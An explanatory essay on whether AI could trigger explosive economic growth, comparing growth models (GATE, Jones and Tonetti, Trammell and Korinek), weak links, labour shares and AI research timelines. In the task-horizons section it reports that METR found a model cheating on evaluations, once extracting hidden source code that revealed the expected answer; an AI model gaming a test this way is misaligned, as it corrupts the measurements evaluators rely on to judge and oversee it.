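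It is unclear how high the share could go. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, supports much larger investments than companies were making. The optimal investment in this model is $25 trillion at once, more than thirty times what the four companies plan to spend on AI in 2026. Epoch AI calls this result dubious. Nobody knows what the return on such an investment would be. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors reacted with disbelief.

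Epoch AI expects investors to proceed in steps, perhaps increasing computing power tenfold and then waiting to see how much revenue it brings in before paying for the next increase. This wait slows the money loop, in addition to the time construction takes. If each step took three years, computing power would grow about 115 percent a year with tenfold increases, but only 26 percent a year if disappointing revenue led investors to settle for doubling it each time.

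## Replacing labour in the production of goods and services

Growth could also speed up without research if machines did people's work and built more machines. Output would then no longer depend on the number of workers. The growth rate would depend on how much of its output the economy invests and how quickly machines repay their cost.

### Growth by accumulating machines

Each year, an economy spends part of its output on new capital, while some of the old capital wears out. If s is the share of output invested, Y/K is yearly output per unit of capital, and δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out in a year, called depreciation, then

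growth rate of capital = s × Y/K − δ

Suppose that investment is 25 percent of output, capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, and annual output is a third of the capital stock, roughly the ratio in rich countries today. Capital then grows by 3.3 percent a year.

If production needs workers, and neither their number nor technology changes, this growth fades. With a capital share of a third, each doubling of capital cuts output per unit of capital by 37 percent. Once that ratio falls to 0.2, investment only replaces the capital that wears out, and growth stops. By then, the economy has 2.15 times its initial capital but produces only 29 percent more output.

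If machines can do everything that workers do, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and Y/K stays constant at some level A. Output then grows as fast as capital:

growth rate of output = s × A − δ

The economy keeps growing indefinitely at 3.3 percent a year if A is one third, and at 20 percent a year if A is 1, which doubles it in less than four years. So replacing labour stops growth from fading, but growth is fast only if the machines repay their cost quickly.

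| Yearly output per unit of capital | Time to produce its own cost | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 0% |
| 0.33 | 3 years | 3.3% |
| 1 | 1 year | 20% |
| 1.4 | 8.6 months | 30% |

Machines that wear out quickly have to repay their cost even faster. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) uses depreciation rates from 2.6 percent a year for buildings to 31.5 percent for computers. If all capital wore out like computers, an economy with an A of 1 would shrink by 6.5 percent a year, and it would need an A of about 2 to grow by 20 percent a year.

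A model in Trammell and Korinek's review can be used to relate growth to the price of a robot. In the model, owners of capital can buy ordinary equipment or robots that do anything a worker does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker produces $150,000 a year using $450,000 of equipment. If capital's share of income is a third, an economy where robots do all the work does best to put two thirds of its capital into robots and one third into equipment. A $33,000 robot then gets only $17,000 of equipment and produces $50,000 a year, which repays the combined investment in one year and gives 20 percent growth. If a robot costs $173,000, repayment takes three years and growth is 3.3 percent.

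In the same example, companies would start replacing workers at a much higher robot price, about $900,000, because a robot that saved a $100,000 wage would then earn the same return as other equipment. But at that price, a robot economy would produce too little to replace its worn-out machines. Automation can therefore become profitable long before machines are cheap enough to drive growth by themselves. Trammell and Korinek add that rising wages would eventually make robots profitable even if robots never improved, as long as someone can build them at some cost. This makes automation likely in the long run but doesn't help predict when it will happen.

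If A is constant, growth rises while machines replace labour and then levels off, so the takeoff continues only if A keeps rising. If A starts at 1 and rises by 2 percent a year, growth increases from 22 percent to about 27 percent after ten years. A fall in saving could slow this acceleration, but Trammell and Korinek show that it could not stop it under standard assumptions about savers, because the return on investment keeps rising.

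### Why automating research alone is less certain

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would robustly raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not. The main reason is that machines that build machines face no diminishing returns in the formula above, so growth doesn't depend on β. Capital only has to become a "gross substitute" for labour, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. Estimates for today's economy are 1 or below.

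If AI automates research but not production, people still have to make all the goods, and better ideas only make those people more productive. The long-run growth rate then depends on r, the returns to research, which is about one third for the whole economy. With population growth of 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run productivity growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. Trammell and Korinek also cite a higher estimate of r, 0.6, which allows for a fall in the average ability of researchers as the profession grew. At that value, growth would rise from 0.6 to 1.5 percent.

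Growth could be very different in the years before the economy settles at its long-run rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This capacity has been doubling every ten months. Such a workforce could speed up progress for a while, and might work out how to automate production in that time. Long-run growth rates are a poor guide to this possibility, which is the one that matters for a takeoff within a few years.

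Other limits on automated research would remain even if r were high. Some knowledge comes only from using a technology, so research may need information that grows no faster than the economy. Competition can also discourage research. A company profits from inventing a better process only until someone invents an even better one, and if that happened every few weeks, few companies would pay for the next invention. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

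One condition for the production result is that machines must replace people in making consumer goods as well as in making machines. Suppose robots build robots and the capital stock grows by 20 percent a year, but consumer goods still need workers, with capital's share constant at a third. Consumption then grows by only 6.7 percent a year. If capital substitutes for labour less easily than this example assumes, the shortage of workers eventually limits consumption growth to the rate at which technology makes those workers more productive.

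Natural resources also matter, because some of them, such as land, can't be manufactured. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. If it stayed at 5 percent and machines did all the work, each percentage point of TFP growth would support 20 points of output growth in the long run, compared with about 1.5 today. Growth would then level off at a very high rate. It would slow much more if resources became a strict limit because nothing could substitute for them. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this soon. They point out, for instance, that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface.

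Growth can accelerate even if capital isn't a gross substitute for labour at the start. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines and people can be complements at any given level of automation. But as the economy accumulates capital and data, machines can take over more tasks, until labour hardly matters and output becomes infinite in finite time. This result assumes that no group of tasks is permanently impossible to automate. Without capital accumulation, growth in the model stays finite.

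The word "robustly" therefore applies only to what would follow once machines could do the work, and not to how soon they could. Automating production has a more certain effect on growth than automating research, but it needs more technology that does not exist yet. Automating research requires AI that can do the work of researchers, while automating production also requires machines that can lay pipes, repair cables and care for patients.

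### What GATE adds

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, describes how spending on AI produces machine workers. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Training with more effective compute produces AI that can do more kinds of task, and the rest of the computing power runs "digital workers" that do them. Part of the extra output then pays for more compute. *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, reports that growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent while automation is under way.

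The model produces very fast growth well before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, annual growth can exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of them.

These results are surprising because tasks in GATE are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Even unlimited digital workers can therefore raise the economy's total labour input only up to a ceiling, which depends on the tasks people still do. The accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), gives the formula for combining tasks. The table applies it with the default elasticity to two extreme cases, in which people whose tasks are automated either move freely to the remaining tasks or stop working. Its figures are not from the paper.

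| Tasks automated | Highest possible labour input if workers move | If they stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times today's | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

If AI's share of tasks stayed at 30 percent, labour input growing by 20 percent a year would reach the ceiling after about five years. Growth stays fast in GATE because automation continues. The model assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough compute and innovation, and each advance in automation raises the ceiling.

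Potlogea and Ho added three optional frictions to the model to slow growth: workers cannot change tasks, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and companies invest too little in research because others share the benefits. With all three, growth is still 12 percent when 40 percent of tasks are automated, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The result is therefore fairly robust to frictions of this kind, but it depends mostly on the assumption that full automation is possible, which none of the three removes.

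The timing is much less believable. With its default settings, GATE predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The figure is this high partly because the model assumes that a single planner makes all the decisions, foresees the gains from automation, and invests an enormous amount in AI at the start. Accounting for uncertainty about automation and the shared benefits of research reduces this investment from 24 to 15 percent of world output. Epoch AI presents the outputs as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and warns that the numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

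Some omissions make GATE's results too low. GATE keeps TFP constant, so AI never invents a better medicine or a cheaper building material. According to the paper, letting AI raise TFP would often lead to infinite output in finite time, which the method for solving the model can't easily handle. GATE also omits the need for robots, which makes the results too high. Its digital workers can replace people at every task, including physical ones.

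### Robots and physical work

Growiec and colleagues divide production into physical action, which they call hardware, and instructions, which they call software. Hardware includes human muscles, machines and computer chips, while software includes human thought and computer programs. Every product needs both, so better instructions are of limited use without hardware, such as robots, to carry them out.

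By one estimate, cognitive tasks made up about 64 percent of work in the United States in 2019. Suppose AI could do all of these tasks but no manual ones. Under GATE's formula, labour input could then rise to at most 13 times today's level if everyone moved to manual work, and about 5 times if nobody did. Reaching either level would take many years of fast growth, but growth from this source would then stop unless robots took over the manual work.

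Growiec and colleagues also fitted their framework to US data from 1968 to 2019. In the best match, human muscle and machines are perfect substitutes, but human thought and computer programs are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.36. If so, physical work is easy to automate, and AI only has to supply the missing instructions. However, they chose these values to match a few broad facts, including average growth and the labour share. They did not measure how well machines replace people at particular jobs, which varies even for physical work, since an excavator can replace a hundred people with shovels but is little use for threading a cable through an old wall.

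They expect AI to eventually replace human thought completely, and the economy then to grow as fast as computing power, which would mean 20 to 30 percent a year if Moore's law continued. This comparison is too generous, because computing power grew this fast while it was a small part of the economy and could draw money and workers from the rest. Physical capital as a whole grew by only 2.8 percent a year in their data. For the entire economy to grow by 25 percent a year, with a quarter of output invested and 5 percent depreciation, capital, including warehouses, power lines and roads, would have to produce output worth its own cost in ten months.

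### Coal and the end of dependence on land

The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for growth accelerating when production becomes less dependent on a limiting input. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that productivity in England did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to production depending less on land, rather than to productivity growth.

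Before steam power, most energy came from land, as fodder for horses, food for workers and firewood for stoves. Adding workers and tools to the same fields therefore produced less and less extra output. If land has a 40 percent share in production, for example, doubling both labour and capital raises output by only 52 percent. If land's share falls to 10 percent, the same doubling raises output by 87 percent, even though no existing method of production has improved.

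The evidence for such a fall comes from rents. After 1760, labour and capital grew rapidly, which should have made land scarce and expensive. But Bouscasse and colleagues find that rents rose only modestly, and infer that land had become much less important. They connect this with coal, which supplied 92 percent of the energy used in England and Wales by 1850. Energy from coal rose twentyfold between 1700 and 1850, while energy from all other sources rose by 72 percent. Their model does not include coal explicitly, so the link rests on these figures and the timing.

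In the comparison with AI, labour takes the place of land. An optimist could even argue that the effect should be larger this time, because the economy still needed workers after land stopped limiting growth. If labour stopped limiting growth too, the economy would need little except capital.

However, the precedent gives little support for a takeoff within a few years. Productivity growth of 5 percent a decade is about half a percent a year. Even energy use, where coal had its most direct effect, grew by 2.6 percent a year between 1800 and 1850. Coal already supplied half of the energy in England and Wales in 1700, a century before growth accelerated. It could heat homes and boil salt water, but it could not turn a mill or pull a load until engineers had built good steam engines. AI that does half of all tasks might similarly leave the economy dependent on people for the other half.

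Labour is also much harder to replace than land was. To replace land, coal only had to supply heat and motion, which it did equally well in a brewery and a cotton mill. People do thousands of different jobs, and a machine that replaces accountants doesn't replace nurses.

### The labour share of the AI supply chain

This route to growth depends on whether the machines can multiply without more people. That in turn depends on the labour share of the whole supply chain, which also appeared in one of the definitions of takeoff. A single company's accounts can understate this share, because its suppliers employ people too. If every company in the chain spends 15 percent of its costs on wages and 50 percent on supplies, labour accounts for 30 percent of the first company's costs once the whole chain is counted.

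The total determines how long machines can keep accumulating with a fixed workforce. The next table uses the growth formula above, with 25 percent investment, 5 percent depreciation and an A that starts at 1. It assumes that the sector makes its own machines and that the labour share stays constant.

| Labour share of the whole chain | Extra output from twice as many machines | How far machines multiply before growth stops |
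|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 15-fold |
| 30% | 62% | 214-fold |
| 10% | 87% | Almost 10 million-fold |
| 0% | 100% | No limit |

The labour share doesn't have to reach zero for the AI sector to be practically independent of labour. With a labour share of 60 percent, a lack of workers would stop the sector's growth before its output tripled, but with a share of 10 percent, scarce materials or some other limit would stop it long before a lack of workers did.

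The labour share is more informative than the growth of the AI industry. A small industry can double every year by hiring people from the rest of the economy, as AI companies and their builders do now, but it can't keep doing so once it employs much of the workforce. The labour share can also be estimated from today's accounts and wage data, without guessing what future AI will be able to do.

Labour's share has to be measured against costs rather than price, because high profits can make an industry look automated when it isn't. If a chip costs $5,000 to make, including $2,000 in wages, wages are 40 percent of costs. If a shortage lets the maker charge $25,000, wages are 8 percent of the price, although the same people are doing the work.

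The trend in labour's share of the supply chain matters even more than its level. If some human tasks are hard to automate, their cost will rise as machines multiply, and the labour share will go up again. A share that kept falling while the industry expanded would be much better evidence that machines can increasingly be built without people. Trammell and Korinek mention unfinished research on the supply chains of robots and computers that has found little sign of this so far.

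## Why faster AI progress may not bring faster growth

AI could improve very quickly and still do little for growth if production depends on tasks that AI can't do. Economists call such tasks weak links because they limit output no matter how well the other tasks are done.

Suppose a company sells custom kitchens. Designing one takes a worker a day, and so does installing it. With five designers and five installers, the company completes five kitchens a day. AI then takes over the design work at no cost. The company still completes five kitchens a day if the designers leave, or ten if they all retrain as installers. After that, even perfect, instant design can't raise output.

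Design used to account for half of the company's wage bill, but installation now accounts for all of it. The company can't save any more money on design, because design already costs nothing.

Few tasks depend on each other so rigidly. For example, a careful design can save an installer some time, so more of one task can partly make up for a lack of the other. The table assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, equal spending on both tasks at the start, and no change in how much work people put into the slow task.

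| Productivity at the fast task | Output | Share of spending on the fast task | Extra output from doubling productivity again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.5% |

Output can never more than double, and the same limit applies to research effort when the stock of chips is fixed and the elasticity is the same. Economists call the shift of spending towards the slow task Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Installation gets more expensive relative to everything else, even though nobody has become worse at it.

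Computers don't seem to have easily replaced other inputs, even as they got cheaper. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computers had been an easy replacement, businesses would have spent a growing share on them as prices fell. But older computers couldn't do whole jobs, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

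### How much a free task is worth

Suppose AI starts doing some tasks for nothing. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and nothing else changes, Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies this to software, about 2 percent of US output, and to a group of cognitive tasks that makes up a third of output, or half of what workers earn.

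| Elasticity σ | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti now use a σ of 0.3, and Epoch AI's model GATE uses about 0.6. This difference explains much of the disagreement between them. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be at the low end of that range or below it, because those estimates also include the effect of companies automating new tasks. Nobody has measured σ for an economy in which AI does most office work.

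The assumption that nothing else changes is also strong, because it implies that everyone who used to do the automated tasks stays idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain from free cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 78 percent instead of 19 percent. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Over ten years, a 19 percent gain adds less than 2 percent a year to output, and a 78 percent gain adds about 6 percent a year. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the real gain would probably fall between the two.

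### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti also wanted to know how much automation had contributed to past growth, which required the share of tasks that machines did in each decade. No statistical agency collects these figures, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate when machines had taken over each one.

By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did. Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data on output, capital, labour and incomes, and inferred that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened.

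In their account, automating a task adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because a company replaces a worker when the machine becomes just as cheap. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at a task where people had hardly improved. AI that has only just become cheaper than an office worker would therefore do little for output in its first year.

Jones and Tonetti then used the model to simulate the future, with automation and research each speeding up the other. In the January 2026 version, output per person was only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19 percent higher by 2060. In the March version, which lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3, the gain by 2060 was 13 percent. Growth keeps rising in both versions, which technically makes this a takeoff, but almost nobody would notice it for decades.

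These figures assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, which is the point in dispute. Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In that simulation, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of them.

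In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, output after twenty years was 4 percent above the old trend. When they added a one-time 25 percent increase in research productivity, output was 22 percent above the trend. AI companies expect a much larger increase from automated research.

In January, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates of automation the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the evidence that automation drove past growth disappears.

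The two versions of the model also differ on whether growth eventually explodes. It does if the strength of the model's feedback loops exceeds 1, the same threshold as in the multi-sector condition for automating hardware and software. The strength was 1.40 in the January version, where growth explodes, and 0.95 in the March version, where growth levels off at 19 percent a year. Yet the two versions give similar results for 2060. With a strength of 1.40 and initial growth of 1.4 percent a year, a simple version of the model takes 178 years to reach a singularity.

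### Automation fast enough to overcome weak links

For Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fast enough automation can overcome weak links, so the disagreement is about speed. As AI takes over tasks, people can concentrate on the ones that remain, so the weak links get more workers. If machines keep improving fast enough to hold capital's share of income steady, Jones and Tonetti's model gives approximately

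growth of output per person = 0.5% + x / (1 − σ)

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 0.5 percent is the assumed rate at which people get better at their own tasks. The table uses an elasticity of 0.3. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Human tasks automated each year | Time until half of them are gone | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
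| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 4% (the computer industry) | 17 years | 6.2% |
| 7% | 10 years | 10.5% |
| 21% | 3.3 years | 30.5% |

Past growth was somewhat lower than in the first row because other influences subtracted about 0.6 percentage points a year, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate. Weak links evidently don't rule out very fast growth, even at a low elasticity. But growth of 30 percent would require machines to take over tasks about twelve times as fast as they have since 1950. For growth to keep rising, x has to keep rising too, even though the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate.

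In the fastest scenario in a talk by Jones, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. In a blog post about the talk, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30 percent by then, because they expect automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes. By the formula above, 30 percent growth would require automating about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year.

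In GATE, growth exceeds 20 percent when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, while in Jones and Tonetti's model machines already do 81 percent. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Jones and Tonetti count tasks that machines took over long ago, such as threshing grain, while GATE's figure covers work that people do now. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the timing of GATE's acceleration depends on how strongly tasks limit one another.

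### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are "extremely bullish on AI", but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, and Moll has bet money against very fast growth. Growth of 4 to 5 percent would still make people about twice as rich in 15 years, while growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

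They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. In their view, it requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the products that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology then advances explosively.

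Fast automation across the economy has little precedent. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race showed that the technology worked. Participants in a workshop at the IMF expected the gains from AI to be limited by shortages of energy, grid capacity and data centres, by organisational problems, and by work that requires someone to be physically present.

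Slow adoption reduces annual growth even if it leaves the eventual gain unchanged. If AI can raise output by 50 percent, it adds 14 percent a year to output when businesses adopt it over three years, but only 2.7 percent a year when they take fifteen.

Regulation can also keep faster AI progress from bringing faster growth. Suppose a new drug takes one year to design and eight years to test. If AI makes the design instant but the law still requires the same tests, the drug arrives after eight years instead of nine. If a law requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis, the doctor's time limits the number of diagnoses, however good the AI is. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI after it becomes technically capable. Governments can change such rules, though, and may feel pressure to do so if other countries are growing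 much faster. AI software can also spread more quickly than electricity did, since an office that already has computers needs no new wiring.

The assumption about spending raises the problem of Baumol's cost disease again. Statisticians calculate economic growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose the output of automated products grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent. The economy grows by 15.5 percent if half of spending goes on automated products, 6.8 percent if that share falls to a fifth, and 3.9 percent if it falls to a tenth. Moll and Imas expect that messy jobs, scarce materials, and services where customers value the human relationship will resist automation. New products could keep the automated share of spending up if AI invents things that people want more than another hour with a therapist or a seat at a concert. Computers'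 share of income has fallen since 2000, which gives some reason to doubt that this will happen.

When machines replace workers, more of the economy's income goes to the machines' owners, who may spend less of it than workers would. Suppose workers spend 95 percent of their income and owners 40 percent. If workers' share of income falls from 60 to 40 percent, consumption falls from 73 to 62 percent of output. Investment then has to rise from 27 to 38 percent of output to make up the difference. If companies do invest that much, growth is faster because the economy accumulates machines more quickly. If they expect too few customers and hold back, sales fall and a recession could follow. Fast growth is therefore possible despite weak consumption, but it depends on companies being confident that new factories will be profitable.

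The weak links that limit AI's benefits also make the economy vulnerable to cyberattacks. Jones points out that damaging a single link can be very costly, so AI might do harm sooner than it brings large benefits. He gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An attack that destroyed 5 percent of a year's output would cut that year's growth from 12 to about 6 percent, but growth would rebound as the economy recovered. Cyberattacks would keep growth low only if they were frequent and very destructive, or if they frightened businesses out of using AI at all.

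Automated research has weak links too. Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert". Discoveries in many fields also depend on slow experiments, and returns to research diminish much faster in the economy as a whole than in software.

Moll and Imas are probably too strict to require all five assumptions. If machines could do all the work and repaid their cost in less than nine months, the economy could grow by 30 percent a year without any further research. But machines that cheap don't exist, and inventing them may well require automated research. The assumptions about the speed of automation and spending are much harder to drop, because growth can't be fast while most spending goes to work that AI hasn't affected.

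### Two forecasts from one formula

Even economists who use the same formula can disagree tenfold about how much AI will raise productivity. Daron Acemoglu published one such forecast in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published another that year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. Multiplying the first four rows of the table gives the ten-year gain in total factor productivity (TFP).

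| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | About 10 |

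Most of the gap comes from the first two inputs, which describe how much work AI will take over. Acemoglu's figures imply that companies will profitably automate tasks worth less than 5 percent of output, while Aghion and Bunel's imply 30 percent. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains why Acemoglu's estimate is so low. He thinks AI learns easy tasks quickly because it is clear whether the result is right, but can only imitate average human performance at hard tasks, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough. Workers displaced from call centres and data processing then move into health care, education and skilled trades, where AI contributes little.

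Both forecasts date from 2024, so neither reflects the capabilities AI has gained since. Korinek, Jones and colleagues use a similar formula for scenarios up to 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, companies use it in 60 percent of the cases where they could, and costs fall by about 55 percent in the cases where they use it. TFP then rises by 13.4 percent in six years, or about 2.1 percentage points a year.

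The formula can't produce a takeoff, whatever the inputs, because it adds up one-off savings on existing tasks. Even if AI could do every task at no cost, every company used it, and the labour share was 60 percent, TFP would rise by 60 percent over the decade, or just under 5 percent a year. Economists intend the formula for small changes, and it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research and so makes later gains larger. The two forecasts are therefore useful for judging what AI could add by taking over existing work, but not for testing the argument for an explosion.

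### AI that improves mainly at AI research

A takeoff in AI capabilities might not improve the abilities that most businesses need. Cunningham and colleagues model this by giving AI a broad ability, which raises economic output, and a narrow ability, which helps it improve algorithms and is all that the AI research loop requires.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency has an elasticity of 1.2, as in the earlier example, which is above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose also that each 1 percent gain in efficiency weakens the effect of further gains on broad ability by 0.3 percent. The relevant figure for broad ability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, algorithms are improving at four times their initial rate, but broad ability is improving at only half its initial rate.

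AI progress could speed up without bringing faster growth because companies can cheaply and quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, but can't so easily check whether an AI manager made a good decision, and may lack the data to train one. Acemoglu also distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones by how easy it is to check the results. Cunningham and colleagues add that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI might surpass AI researchers at such work long before it surpasses nurses or sales managers at theirs.

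They admit that dividing tasks cleanly into easy and hard to check is a strong simplification. An acceleration in tasks that are easy to check would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, and so have some effect on the economy. Progress there could also eventually spill over into work that is harder to check. An AI company with very capable automated researchers would have a strong incentive to have them work on broader abilities, which would bring in most of the revenue. Their success would depend partly on whether they could get the necessary data without years of experience in real workplaces.

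Even in programming, where results are fairly easy to check, faster work doesn't automatically lead to more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity far more than software releases. We would expect this gap if reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to build limited the pace of releases. AI may take over some of that work too, and releases could then catch up. But more releases would add little to economic output if few people wanted the new software.

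## The case for a takeoff within a few years

The argument for a takeoff by the early 2030s is a chain of four claims, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. By about 2030, AI can do nearly all the work of AI research.
2. The AI research loop then sustains itself, so AI progress keeps speeding up.
3. Automation spreads beyond software to chips, robots and ordinary work.
4. Output responds within a few years.

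Weak links mainly threaten the last two claims. The first claim is the easiest to test, because researchers can already measure how much research work AI does.

### Task horizons

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. A system's task horizon is usually the length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's original tests, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every four months, but by 2026 those tests were no longer reliable. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated its attempts to cheat.

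After adding much longer tasks, METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach a working month in spring 2027 and a working year in about May 2028. Even if the doubling time lengthened to seven months, it would reach a working year around the end of 2029.

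But a computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that require more judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research is probably more like these tests than like fixing a bug.

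OpenAI's own figures show a similar gap. Its coding agents now complete more than twice as many of its research tasks as in March but still fail at most of them, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
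| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they assign as the agents improved. If they now assign harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

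A rough calculation from OpenAI's four percentages suggests that both sides are partly right. Fitting a standard curve to them gives a horizon at 50 percent success of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the autumn, a doubling every five or six months. At 80 percent success, the horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, though these figures are especially uncertain because they lie far outside the data. The agents seem to be completing longer tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. That may be enough when a researcher can easily discard failures, but not when an undetected error spoils a month of work.

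### Dates for automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when AI will reach the Automated Coder stage. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

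In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. It had also stopped relying only on METR's horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Its preferred method now uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The gain is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

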